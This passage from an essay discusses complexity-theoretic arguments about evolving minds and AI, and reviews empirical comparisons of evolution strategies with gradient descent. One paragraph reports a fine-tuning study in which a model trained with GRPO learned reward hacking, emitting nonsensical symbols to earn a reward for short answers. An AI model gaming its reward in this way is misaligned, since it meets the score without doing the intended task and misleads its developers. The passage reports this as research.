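- a set R of representations, and a perception function p that gives the organism's representation of each situation (two situations may look the same);
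- a set A of actions;
- an evaluation function m, which scores what the organism does in a situation from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal);
- a class of cognitive architectures, where each architecture C consists of one or more rules that turn representations into actions, and has a cost;
- two thresholds, v_min for the lowest acceptable average score and d_max for the highest acceptable cost.

The problem is to find an architecture C in the class that satisfies

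(1/|S|) × Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min and cost(C) ≤ d_max,

where |S| is the number of situations and the sum runs over all of them. The class of architectures is the search space, and the average score plays the part of the fitness function. Evolution gets perception for free in this model. Having to evolve p as well could not make its task easier.

Each theory of the mind then corresponds to a different class of architectures.

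| Theory | Restriction on the architecture | Is adaptation tractable in the formal sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | One fast rule that ignores all but a few bits of each representation | No |
| Massive modularity | Several rules in parallel, each ignoring all but a few bits, with at most a third as many rules as situations | No |
| Resource-rationality | One fast rule whose cost stays within the limit | No |
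| Classical rationality | One rule that always picks the action with the highest value | Yes |

The limit on the number of modules prevents evolution from storing a separate response for every situation. The table covers four of the paper's five theorems. The remaining theorem is a general result that adaptation is NP-hard for at least one class of architectures.

### From a covering puzzle to a mind

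Rich and colleagues prove the negative results by translating a puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets into adaptation problems. The puzzle consists of a collection of objects, whose number is a multiple of three, and a list of triples of those objects. The question is whether some of the triples together contain every object exactly once. Computer scientists already knew that this is NP-hard, so the proof can proceed as follows:

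1. Suppose that somebody has a fast method for finding good architectures.
2. Take any exact cover puzzle and quickly translate it into an adaptation problem that has a solution if and only if the puzzle does.
3. Apply the fast method to the adaptation problem.
4. Translate the answer back into an answer to the puzzle.

This would be a fast method for exact cover, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Rich and colleagues compare the technique to a parent turning a difficult scheduling problem into a map for a child to colour, then reading the schedule off the coloured map. If scheduling is hard and the translation is easy, colouring maps must be hard too.

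Designing a mind can amount to solving a covering puzzle, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a forest has 300 kinds of predator and 1,000 possible warning signs, such as a smell or a cry, and that exactly three kinds of predator produce each sign. An animal should run if a predator is nearby and stay where it is otherwise, but its brain has room for only 100 signs. Those signs can cover all 300 kinds only if no two signs share a predator, which makes them an exact cover. The finished animal has the easy task of running when it notices one of its signs. But there are about 6 × 10^139 ways to choose 100 signs from 1,000, and no known method quickly finds an exact cover in every such forest as the numbers of predators and signs increase.

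For classical rationality, evolution only has to supply one short program, which goes through every combination of actions and situations and picks the best. The program is equally short however complicated the world is, so it is easy to find, but running it may take longer than the age of the universe. A fast mind can therefore still be hard to find.

This theorem depends on ignoring the resources that thinking uses, which the model counts only for resource-rationality. A real animal that spent years on each decision would starve. Rich and colleagues argue that the other three theories have not been shown to explain any better how good decisions can be tractable. Those theories make thinking easy but require evolution to solve a hard problem, whereas under the classical theory evolution's problem is easy and the brain's is hard. Rich and colleagues do not claim that classically rational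 minds evolved, and they note that this may have been impossible for other reasons.

### Random search and good-enough solutions

One might object that evolution is random and has no goal, so limits on algorithms don't apply to it. Rich and colleagues answer that they already treat evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection. Random search is still computation, and it cannot tractably solve problems that deterministic methods cannot. This is also an unproved assumption, but most computer scientists accept it. They add that combining biological evolution with cultural evolution, or with a process that does have a goal, would not remove the limit.

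Another objection is that evolution never needed to find the best design, only one that was good enough. Rich and colleagues already allow for this in their definition, because v_min can be any number above zero. They also report that when people expect a change to the definitions to make the problem tractable, a small adjustment to the proof usually shows that it is still intractable.

In the forest example, a low threshold can be as hard to reach as a high one. Suppose there are 300 situations with a predator, one for each kind, and 300 without. A perfect choice of signs has an average score of 1. Now add 5,400 situations in which every action scores zero. The perfect choice now averages only 0.1, so an animal can reach a threshold of 0.1 only by solving the same covering puzzle as before.

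In that case, the threshold is hard to reach only because it equals the best possible score. Suppose a lineage adds one sign at a time, always choosing the sign that reveals the most predators it can't yet detect. If some set of 100 signs reveals all 300 predators, a standard result about covering problems guarantees that 100 such steps will reveal at least 190. An animal from that lineage would do well against competitors that detect 150. So a decent fraction of the best possible score can be easy to reach even when reaching a particular fixed score is as hard as reaching perfection. For some NP-hard problems, though, even a rough approximation is hard to find. Nobody knows which kind of problem the design of brains resembles.

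A related reply is that a rule of thumb may nearly always find good designs. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, considered the equivalent reply for problems that the mind solves. They pointed out that a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem cannot fail on only a finite number of inputs. If it did, someone could store the correct answers for those inputs in a table, and the two together would solve the problem quickly and exactly. The failures must therefore continue as the inputs get larger, although they might be a tiny share of all inputs.

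They also discuss the suggestion that the heuristic succeeds on every input that matters in practice. This could be true, but somebody has to establish which inputs matter and check that the heuristic handles them. Doing so would show that the real problem was easier than the one originally stated. For evolution, this means identifying what made designing brains easier than the worst case.

### Applying the argument to AI

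Applying these theorems to AI requires a small inference. An engineer who wants to evolve an intelligent system has a set of tasks, a class of programs or networks, a score and a limit on the resources the finished system may use. These match the parts of the adaptation problem. If the engineer's class of systems is like one of the three that Rich and colleagues proved hard, no method can reliably find a good system for every possible set of tasks in polynomial time.

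This strengthens the objection that evolution only moves the difficulty. A useful system must be both intelligent and fast, and requiring it to be fast can make it harder to find. Evolution is subject to the same limits as other computations, so calling a search evolution gives no reason to expect it to finish. Any such reason has to come from facts about the tasks, the programs and the score. Someone who knew those facts well might be able to use them directly, without an evolutionary search.

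The argument applies to every method, so it gives no reason to prefer gradient descent or design by hand, and it doesn't imply that evolutionary search will fail. A search may succeed on a particular set of tasks even if no method succeeds on all of them, and an engineer can test whether it does. The objection is strongest against people who treat evolution as a reason to expect success before anyone has tried.

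Defenders of the analogy can answer that evolution has already succeeded once. The existence of people shows at least that an intelligent system can be fast enough to be useful. But knowing that a solution exists does not necessarily make it easier to find. If somebody multiplies two secret 300-digit prime numbers and publishes the product, everyone knows that it has two prime factors, but no published method could find them on existing computers.

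Evolution also found its solution within about four billion years, which is stronger evidence. NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of problems, and life on Earth is one case, so evolution's success here doesn't contradict the theorems. That success suggests that the problem on Earth was not one of the hard cases, unless evolution was lucky, which selection effects make difficult to rule out. Even if the problem was easy to solve by mutating DNA, it may not be easy to solve by changing computer code.

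The existence of people also helps engineers by giving them a finished result to study. Anyone can copy a finished exact cover without searching for it. AI developers similarly train systems on text that people wrote, which raises the question of whether learning to imitate people is tractable.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that building a human-like AI through machine learning is not tractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build one from examples of human behaviour. Each example consists of a situation and something a person did in it. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, none of them contain errors, and she may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

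In the formal problem, AI-by-Learning, each situation is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The model assumes that B_s is the same size in every situation. Dr Ingenia needs a program A, no larger than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the left-hand side must exceed it. This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some constant d. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets the same limit.

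These conditions are very lenient. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, ten of which are human-like in any given situation, so that random behaviour is right one per cent of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the program has to be right 1.01 per cent of the time, and the method has to produce such a program only once in 10,000 attempts. According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable even under these conditions.

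The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random examples, each made up of an n-bit string x and a single bit y, and must decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. In the first case, some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y perfectly from x. In the second, no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^c), for some constant c between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, that advantage is less than one in 10^30. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, even with such a wide gap between the two cases.

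Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. She would test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. At least one attempt would almost certainly beat chance by a measurable margin if a perfect predictor existed, and no attempt could if none existed. She would therefore have a fast way to tell the two cases apart. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so her method cannot exist.

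Van Rooij and colleagues argue from this that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that human-level AI is not inevitable. They call present systems "decoys" that only look human-like. In their view, engineers could not avoid the problem by modelling abilities such as language and reasoning separately, because if building the parts and joining them were both tractable, building the whole would be tractable too.

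### Whether the theorem concerns human behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied within weeks in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), arguing that the proof confuses two distributions. Dr Ingenia set out to learn from human behaviour, but the proof assumes that her method also works on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those examples.

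The proof works if AI-by-Learning requires a method that succeeds on any distribution. But then it concerns learning functions from examples in general, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions cannot be learned efficiently. Human behaviour is a special case with a lot of structure. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules, which excludes most of the distributions the proof allows.

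Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio ad absurdum. Every step of the proof remains the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. A defender could reply that the photographs have a limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as situations grow. But people also deal with situations of limited size, so this defence would also weaken the theorem's application to human-level AI.

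The lenient conditions have the same problem. In the example with 1,000 behaviours, suppose that saying nothing is human-like in one situation out of twenty. A program that never says anything would then be right five per cent of the time, compared with one per cent for random behaviour. Dr Ingenia could find this program by counting which behaviour is most common, and it would pass her test without being intelligent. On real human behaviour, the problem in the theorem is therefore easy. Van Rooij and colleagues chose a low standard so that anything more demanding would be at least as hard. That reasoning is valid for arbitrary distributions, but it does not show that the distribution of human behaviour is a hard one. They also write that existing AI systems fail to meet this standard, which is hard to believe if a silent program can meet it.

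Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is feasible, and he agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. He also considers how someone might repair the proof. A repaired version would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, or it might rely instead on particular human activities that are impossible to learn from examples. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But neither could another person, so this failure would not distinguish machines from people. Other activities become easier to learn if the examples include people's intermediate steps as well as their final answers.

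The last obstacle is inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks are easy to train on photographs because their structure suits images. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no bias is best for every problem, but one may suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy presents inductive bias as a difficulty for anyone repairing the proof, not as an error in the proof, and he accepts that researchers may never find a suitable bias. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the proof's result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions when they choose a type of network.

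The objection that evolution only moves the difficulty also applies to inductive bias. If learning is tractable only for a system with the right bias, something has to find that bias. Evolution found it for humans, acting as an outer loop around each person's learning. AI researchers search for it by comparing designs, and nobody has proved that their search is tractable, although they have the advantage of seeing which designs already work.

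Members of the group have continued to defend their conclusion. They also point out that models of general abilities such as reasoning and planning have been tractable only when they handle a narrow range of inputs. This pattern is more relevant than the theorem, because the models at least describe human abilities. But these models define exactly what the mind computes and require an exact answer every time, whereas a trained network can be useful without meeting any such definition.

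### The reply that humans evolved

If finding a human-like program is intractable, it seems puzzling that evolution found one. Van Rooij and colleagues come closest to answering this when they distinguish whether such a program exists from whether finding it is practical. They assume that human behaviour comes from some computation, so they grant that a suitable program exists, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

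That is a good reply to anyone who infers feasibility from possibility alone, but evolution actually produced human minds. Unless that was luck, one explanation is that evolution solved a different problem. It kept whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce. It never had to replicate a given set of human behaviours, and human behaviour was one of many possible results.

This explanation is plausible, but engineers can use it too. A system can prove a theorem or design a drug without responding as a person would, and for many purposes we would want it to respond better than a person. Even if a repaired proof showed that imitating people is intractable, it would rule out only one way of building intelligent machines. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to "human-level" as well as human-like AI, but their definition is based only on how closely a system's behaviour matches that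 of people.

### A friendly world

Rich and colleagues tentatively explain how minds can be both good and fast. They doubt that evolution made all of cognition tractable by design. They think it more plausible that evolution did part of this work and left minds able to configure their own strategies. They suggest that this can succeed only if the world is "friendly", meaning it tends to present problems that minds, and perhaps evolution, can solve.

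Sudoku shows how much easier an ordinary case can be than the worst case. It is an exact cover problem whose sets have four members instead of three. Putting a 7 in the top left corner, for example, fills that cell and provides the 7 for its row, column and box. Solving Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-hard, yet a computer can solve a newspaper puzzle in a fraction of a second because the clues quickly rule out most of the possibilities.

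Some defenders of general AI think the whole world resembles an ordinary sudoku in this respect. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, answers an argument that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence. It argues that people can function on the Moon, although natural selection never prepared them for it, because the Moon is enough like the Earth for learning from experience to work there. It adds that people would fail in a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past, but that this has no bearing on what AI can do in ours.

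The Moon example is good evidence that existing brains can cope with the world, but weaker evidence that the world makes brains easy to find by search. A well-designed brain might cope with almost any environment even if hardly any sequence of small changes led to such a brain. The evidence that the search is easy comes from the history of animals, which Shulman and Bostrom found only moderately reassuring, and from the experience of engineers.

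Rich and colleagues admit that calling the world friendly is not yet an explanation. It means only that the problem is easier than it might have been, and a cognitive scientist still has to identify what makes it easier. An engineer has less to explain, because if a search keeps producing better systems, the problem is friendly enough for that search so far, even if no one understands why. The objection that evolution only moves the difficulty therefore weakens evolution as an explanation of intelligence more than it weakens evolutionary search as an experiment.

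### The evidence from present systems

No AI system could refute the Ingenia theorem, because the theorem describes how the necessary resources grow as situations become more complex without limit. It gives no level of complexity at which learning becomes impractical. Exponential growth can be manageable at small sizes, and every person and machine deals with situations of limited size.

But van Rooij and colleagues also make practical predictions about the next few decades, and present systems are relevant to those. Since the paper appeared in 2024, systems trained largely on human text have become better at programming and mathematics, which counts against the claim that what they learn is barely related to human abilities. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that their theory predicts impressive systems, and that the resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing, as it did in cases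 they cite. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". But if every success is a sign of poor testing, no result could count against the prediction.

People also disagree about what the tests should measure. One commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, suspected that the case for answering yes relied on behaviourism and the Turing test. That may be a good objection to the claim that a machine has a mind, but it does not help defend the Ingenia theorem, because the theorem's criterion for a program is also purely behavioural.

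The easiest prediction to test is that performance "cannot scale up" to situations as complex as those people handle. If this is right, each increase in complexity should eventually require so much more data and computation that progress stops, whether engineers use evolutionary search or gradient descent. Researchers could check this by measuring how fast the data and computation needed for training grow as tasks get longer and more varied. Steep growth would support van Rooij and colleagues, even though their proof concerns arbitrary distributions, while gentle growth would suggest that human abilities are among the easier things to learn.

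## Evolutionary methods compared with gradient descent, since 2017

The proofs of intractability do not show that either evolutionary search or gradient descent is better, but since 2017 researchers have tested both on neural networks. Most of these tests used evolution strategies, which developed from the method that Rechenberg and Schwefel tried on a hinged plate in 1964.

### Estimating a gradient by trial and error

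Write a network's parameters as a list θ of d numbers, and let F(θ) be the network's score. The gradient ∇F(θ) is another list of d numbers, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each parameter. Gradient descent takes a step in that direction:

θ ← θ + α × ∇F(θ),

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. (Engineers usually minimise an error instead of maximising a score, which only changes the sign.) An algorithm called backpropagation gets all d numbers in one pass by working backwards through the network from its output.

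Evolution strategies need only the score. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the computer draws n random lists ε₁ to εₙ, each with d numbers. It adds a small multiple σ of each list to the parameters, scores the n altered copies, and moves the parameters by a score-weighted average of the changes:

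θ ← θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and its score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The gradient is (3, −1). With σ = 0.1, a random change of (1, 2) raises the score by 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1, and a change of (1, −1) raises it by 0.4. If we weight each change by the rise in score, divide by σ and take the average, we get (2.5, −1), which is close to the gradient.

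All the copies contribute to a single new parent, and none of them survives into the next generation. On average, the new parent moves along the gradient of a blurred score, which gives each point the average score of its surroundings. The blurring lets the method work even if the original score has jumps and so has no gradient in places.

### What the missing information costs

Each altered copy provides one number, while backpropagation provides d. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derived the resulting error for a score that changes in proportion to the parameters. If g is the true gradient and ĝ is the estimate from n random directions, each tried both forwards and backwards, the expected squared error is

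E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((d + 1)/n) × ‖g‖².

The errors have no preferred direction, so nearly all of this is movement at right angles to g. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is therefore about

1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/n) ≈ √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d.

With a thousand perturbations of a million parameters, the cosine between the estimated direction and the gradient is about 0.03, so a small step in the estimated direction raises the score by only 3 per cent as much as an equal step along the gradient. Reaching a cosine of 0.7 would take about a million perturbations. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so an exact gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the score. Where backpropagation is available,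 it can therefore need hundreds of thousands of times less computation for a network of this size. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) tries to narrow this gap by using an approximate gradient to guide the random search.

The number of perturbations a search needs depends on how many directions affect the score. If there are far fewer of these than parameters, the cosine overstates the number needed. Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a quantity from a list of inputs. Suppose an engineer feeds in every input twice. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, because only the sum of each pair of parameters matters. If the engineer also halves the learning rate and the variance of the noise, the search makes exactly the same progress as before, although the cosine is lower. The additional random movement raises one parameter of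 a pair while lowering the other, so it has no effect on the predictions.

### Learning to walk and to play Atari

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in an environment and receives rewards. The environment may be a video game whose workings the system can't see, so backpropagation can't trace how the reward depends on the parameters. The usual solution, called a policy gradient, is to let the network choose its actions partly at random and make the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. But a long game contains thousands of actions, most of which had little to do with the result, and the variance of the gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to their number. Evolution strategies add randomness only once per game, to the parameters, so the length of the game doesn't add to the variance in this way.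 Policy-gradient methods can reduce the variance by giving less weight to distant rewards, at the risk of ignoring actions with lasting effects.

Evolution strategies also run well on many computers at once. If each machine knows the seeds the others use to generate random numbers, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so each machine has to send only one number, its score. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in ten minutes on 1,440. The extra cores shortened training but raised total computation from about 200 core-hours to about 240.

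"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" (2017) compared evolution strategies with published results for A3C, a leading policy-gradient method, on 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies used about three times as many frames, but the total computation was similar because the method doesn't use backpropagation. It scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. In tests on simulated robots, it needed almost eight times as much experience as a gradient-based method to learn to walk on two legs, but less than a third as much to learn to swim.

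In some games, random changes to a standard network often produced copies that took the same action whatever was on the screen, so the search could not use their scores to find improvements. Salimans and colleagues addressed this by making the network's actions more sensitive to small differences in the image. Their method scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has the kind of plateau Minsky described, since a player must do many things right before earning any points.

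Recognising handwritten digits is a fairer test of how much information evolution strategies lose, because backpropagation can compute the exact gradient for comparison. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how well the estimated gradient agreed with the one from backpropagation, then trained a network with evolution strategies. It reached 99 per cent accuracy, the best published result for any evolutionary method, but gradient descent had passed 99 per cent on the same digits in the 1990s. The network had about three million parameters, so even 10,000 perturbations would give a cosine of only about 0.06 by the formula above. That the network still learned well suggests that the errors largely cancel over many steps, or that many of them do no harm.

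*Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), by Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber, used a genetic algorithm that, unlike evolution strategies, did not estimate a gradient. Each generation, the algorithm kept the best networks, copied them and added random noise, without recombination. It trained networks with about four million parameters to play Atari games, and its scores were competitive with those of gradient-based methods and evolution strategies. The paper also tested pure random search, which generated networks and kept the best, and which beat the more sophisticated methods on some games. Those games were evidently easier than people had assumed, so success on them is weak evidence for any particular search method.

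### Evolving the design of a network

In all these experiments, evolutionary search set the network's parameters. It can also choose the network's design in an outer loop, while gradient descent trains each design in an inner loop. The choice of whether to add a layer has no gradient, so the alternatives to evolutionary search are different here.

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used evolution to design neural networks and gradient descent to train them. They started with a population of 1,000 very simple networks. A computer repeatedly picked two at random, deleted the less accurate one, and made an altered copy of the other. The alteration might add a layer, remove a connection or change the learning rate. Gradient descent then trained the copy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best network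 reached 94.6 per cent accuracy. When they replaced selection with random choice, the best result was about 87 per cent, so selection contributed. Some hand-designed networks were already somewhat more accurate.

Two years later Real and another group of colleagues searched a much narrower space, in which people had fixed the network's overall plan and the computer chose only the contents of a repeated module. One of the resulting networks matched or beat the best existing classifiers on ImageNet. In a direct comparison, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, though evolution improved faster at the start. Both beat random search, but by much less than in the first experiment, because the people who designed the narrower space had already limited it to networks that almost all worked well.

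*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le, reduced this help. Its candidates were whole learning algorithms, which started as empty programs. A mutation inserted or deleted an instruction, changed part of one, or rewrote a whole section. The search found linear regression and, in some runs, a two-layer neural network that learned by gradient descent. It later added known refinements, such as averaging the parameters over time. Its best algorithm told two categories of small photographs apart with about 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for a simple hand-designed neural network. The evolutionary search also beat random search by a larger factor as the tasks got harder.

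The designers still fixed the structure of every program, which had one part to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from an example. The system ran the second and third parts on one labelled example after another, so learning from examples was built in rather than evolved. The designers also chose about 65 mathematical operations, including matrix multiplication, and picked tasks small enough for the computer to test thousands of programs a second. The experiment is a partial exception to the poor record of evolved software, but the programs were short and the score rose with every small gain in accuracy. It also provides unusual evidence for gradient descent, since the search could have produced other ways to learn but arrived at this one. Later program searches, such as AlphaEvolve, use language models to propose the changes.

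### Thirty copies of a language model

Few people expected evolution strategies to work on large language models, which have billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The method ran for 500 rounds, and in each round it made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored their answers and updated the parameters.

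Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies mainly with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and gradient descent then makes the words of the better answers more likely. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points and GRPO by 21, with the same number of evaluated answers. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while GRPO left it at 0.5 per cent or less. They used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout but tuned GRPO separately for each model.

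By the formula above, 30 perturbations of seven billion parameters give a cosine of about 0.00007. The method can only work if nearly all directions are irrelevant to the task, which is plausible in fine-tuning. Gradient descent has already trained the model on text, so the model can read the question and do some arithmetic, and the search only has to adjust these abilities. Chatterjee and colleagues found that starting close to a solution can make an otherwise hopeless search feasible, and an evolutionary search from a trained language model has a similar advantage.

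Qiu and colleagues also argue that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. When they rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes taught it to produce nonsensical symbols, while evolution strategies did not. They suggest that averaging the score over slightly changed parameters helps, because a trick that stops working after a slight change earns a low average. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment used only two questions for training and eight for testing.

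### Making the perturbations cheap

Populations as small as thirty copies are used partly because every copy of a large model needs its own random change to every parameter. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL that reduces this work. Most of a network's parameters are in large tables, or matrices. Changing every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix independently takes about 16.8 million random numbers. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and changes each entry by a multiple of the product of its row's number and its column's number. The computer processes the input with the original matrix, which all copies share, and adds a small correction for each copy, so it never has to construct the altered matrices. For billion-parameter models with large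 populations, Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed.

Although each perturbation is simple, the sum over many copies can change the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that, for a matrix of this size, using such simple perturbations increases the variance of the estimate by only about 0.1 per cent. They also found that, for some scores, the average update can push the parameters away from an optimum, though this can't happen if the score is a quadratic function. Their improved version, LOO-ROLL, tries each direction once instead of twice and compares each copy's score with the average of the others. Given the same training time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests, so the comparison with gradient-based methods may still change as evolutionary methods improve.

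Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch. It used only whole numbers between −127 and 127, to which ordinary gradient descent is poorly suited. With a population of 1,048,576, it needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text. A more conventional network, trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step, did worse at 3.58 bits, but the evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Both models were weak, since the ordinary compression program gzip needs about 2.9 bits per byte on a standard sample of Wikipedia. The experiment shows that more computation can partly replace data, but the amount required would be prohibitive for a large model.

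The results for fine-tuning were better. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 per cent on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but from 11 to 13 per cent on another competition. These were recurrent models, which need little memory for each answer, so many copies fit in memory. On the more common transformer models, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

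The theory in the same paper makes it harder to credit these successes to evolution as an alternative to gradients. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided the perturbations shrink fast enough. In that case, evolution strategies follow the same path as gradient descent but with much more noise. In practice, their advantages are lower memory use and the ability to use scores and number formats that backpropagation can't handle.

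### Replications and forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). They used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. This time GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by less than five points. Both studies tested the same two models on Countdown.

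| Model and study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's accuracy on the Qwen model differs by more than 40 points between the studies. Abdi and colleagues reported the peak accuracy during training, which raises the scores of both methods, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Much of the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for evolution strategies may therefore come from comparing them with a weak version of GRPO.

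Abdi and colleagues also found that the Qwen model lost earlier abilities when trained with evolution strategies. After about 200 rounds it had almost stopped improving at Countdown, but its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

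Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explained this movement. If the scores contained no information at all, the parameters would wander at random, and after T rounds with N copies they would be a distance of about

α × √(d × T / N)

from where they started. Hoy and colleagues used a model with four billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.00075 and 30 copies. For 100 rounds the formula gives 87, and they measured 87.3. After 400 rounds it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. Nearly all of the movement was therefore random. GRPO moved the parameters by less than 2 in total.

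Even so, when Hoy and colleagues trained a separate model on each of four tasks for 300 rounds, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5 points. When they used evolution strategies to train one model on the tasks in turn, 300 rounds per task damaged what it had learned earlier. With 100 rounds per task, the model kept those skills, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the score of the model trained with GRPO rose slightly. Random changes to a model's weights that don't affect the task being trained can still damage abilities needed for other tasks.

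*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that large movements inevitably cause forgetting. It reports that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable training settings, and it attributes the earlier losses to overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to a small set of training examples. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both used only 200 examples per task. The paper also reports that when models could answer each question several times, those trained with evolution strategies were more likely than those trained with GRPO to get at least one answer right, which suggests that they kept a wider range of approaches.

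### Where evolutionary search is the better method

How well evolutionary search compares with gradient descent depends mainly on how much information the gradient adds. In its initial training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and backpropagation uses the difference between each prediction and the correct text to compute a correction for every parameter. Evolutionary search uses only the total score and performs much worse on this task, and developers still train large language models from scratch by gradient descent.

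In fine-tuning on final answers, GRPO, like evolution strategies, gets only one score per answer. It can compute how to make each word more likely, but not which words deserved the credit, so its advantage is much smaller. The 2026 comparisons suggest that the two methods are roughly equally accurate in this setting, and an engineer might choose evolution strategies to save memory or to use many loosely connected machines. When the goal is to improve a network's design or a short program, there is usually no gradient to follow, and evolutionary search has often beaten random search, given a suitable search space.

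The claim that evolution is a good method for building AI is therefore true of some parts of the work. The most impressive recent results all come from fine-tuning networks that gradient descent had already trained. Nobody has evolved a language model of comparable ability from random parameters, and the amount of computation Sarkar and colleagues needed for their small example gives little reason to try.

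## Where evolution and AI development differ: time, objective and resources

### What in AI corresponds to evolution

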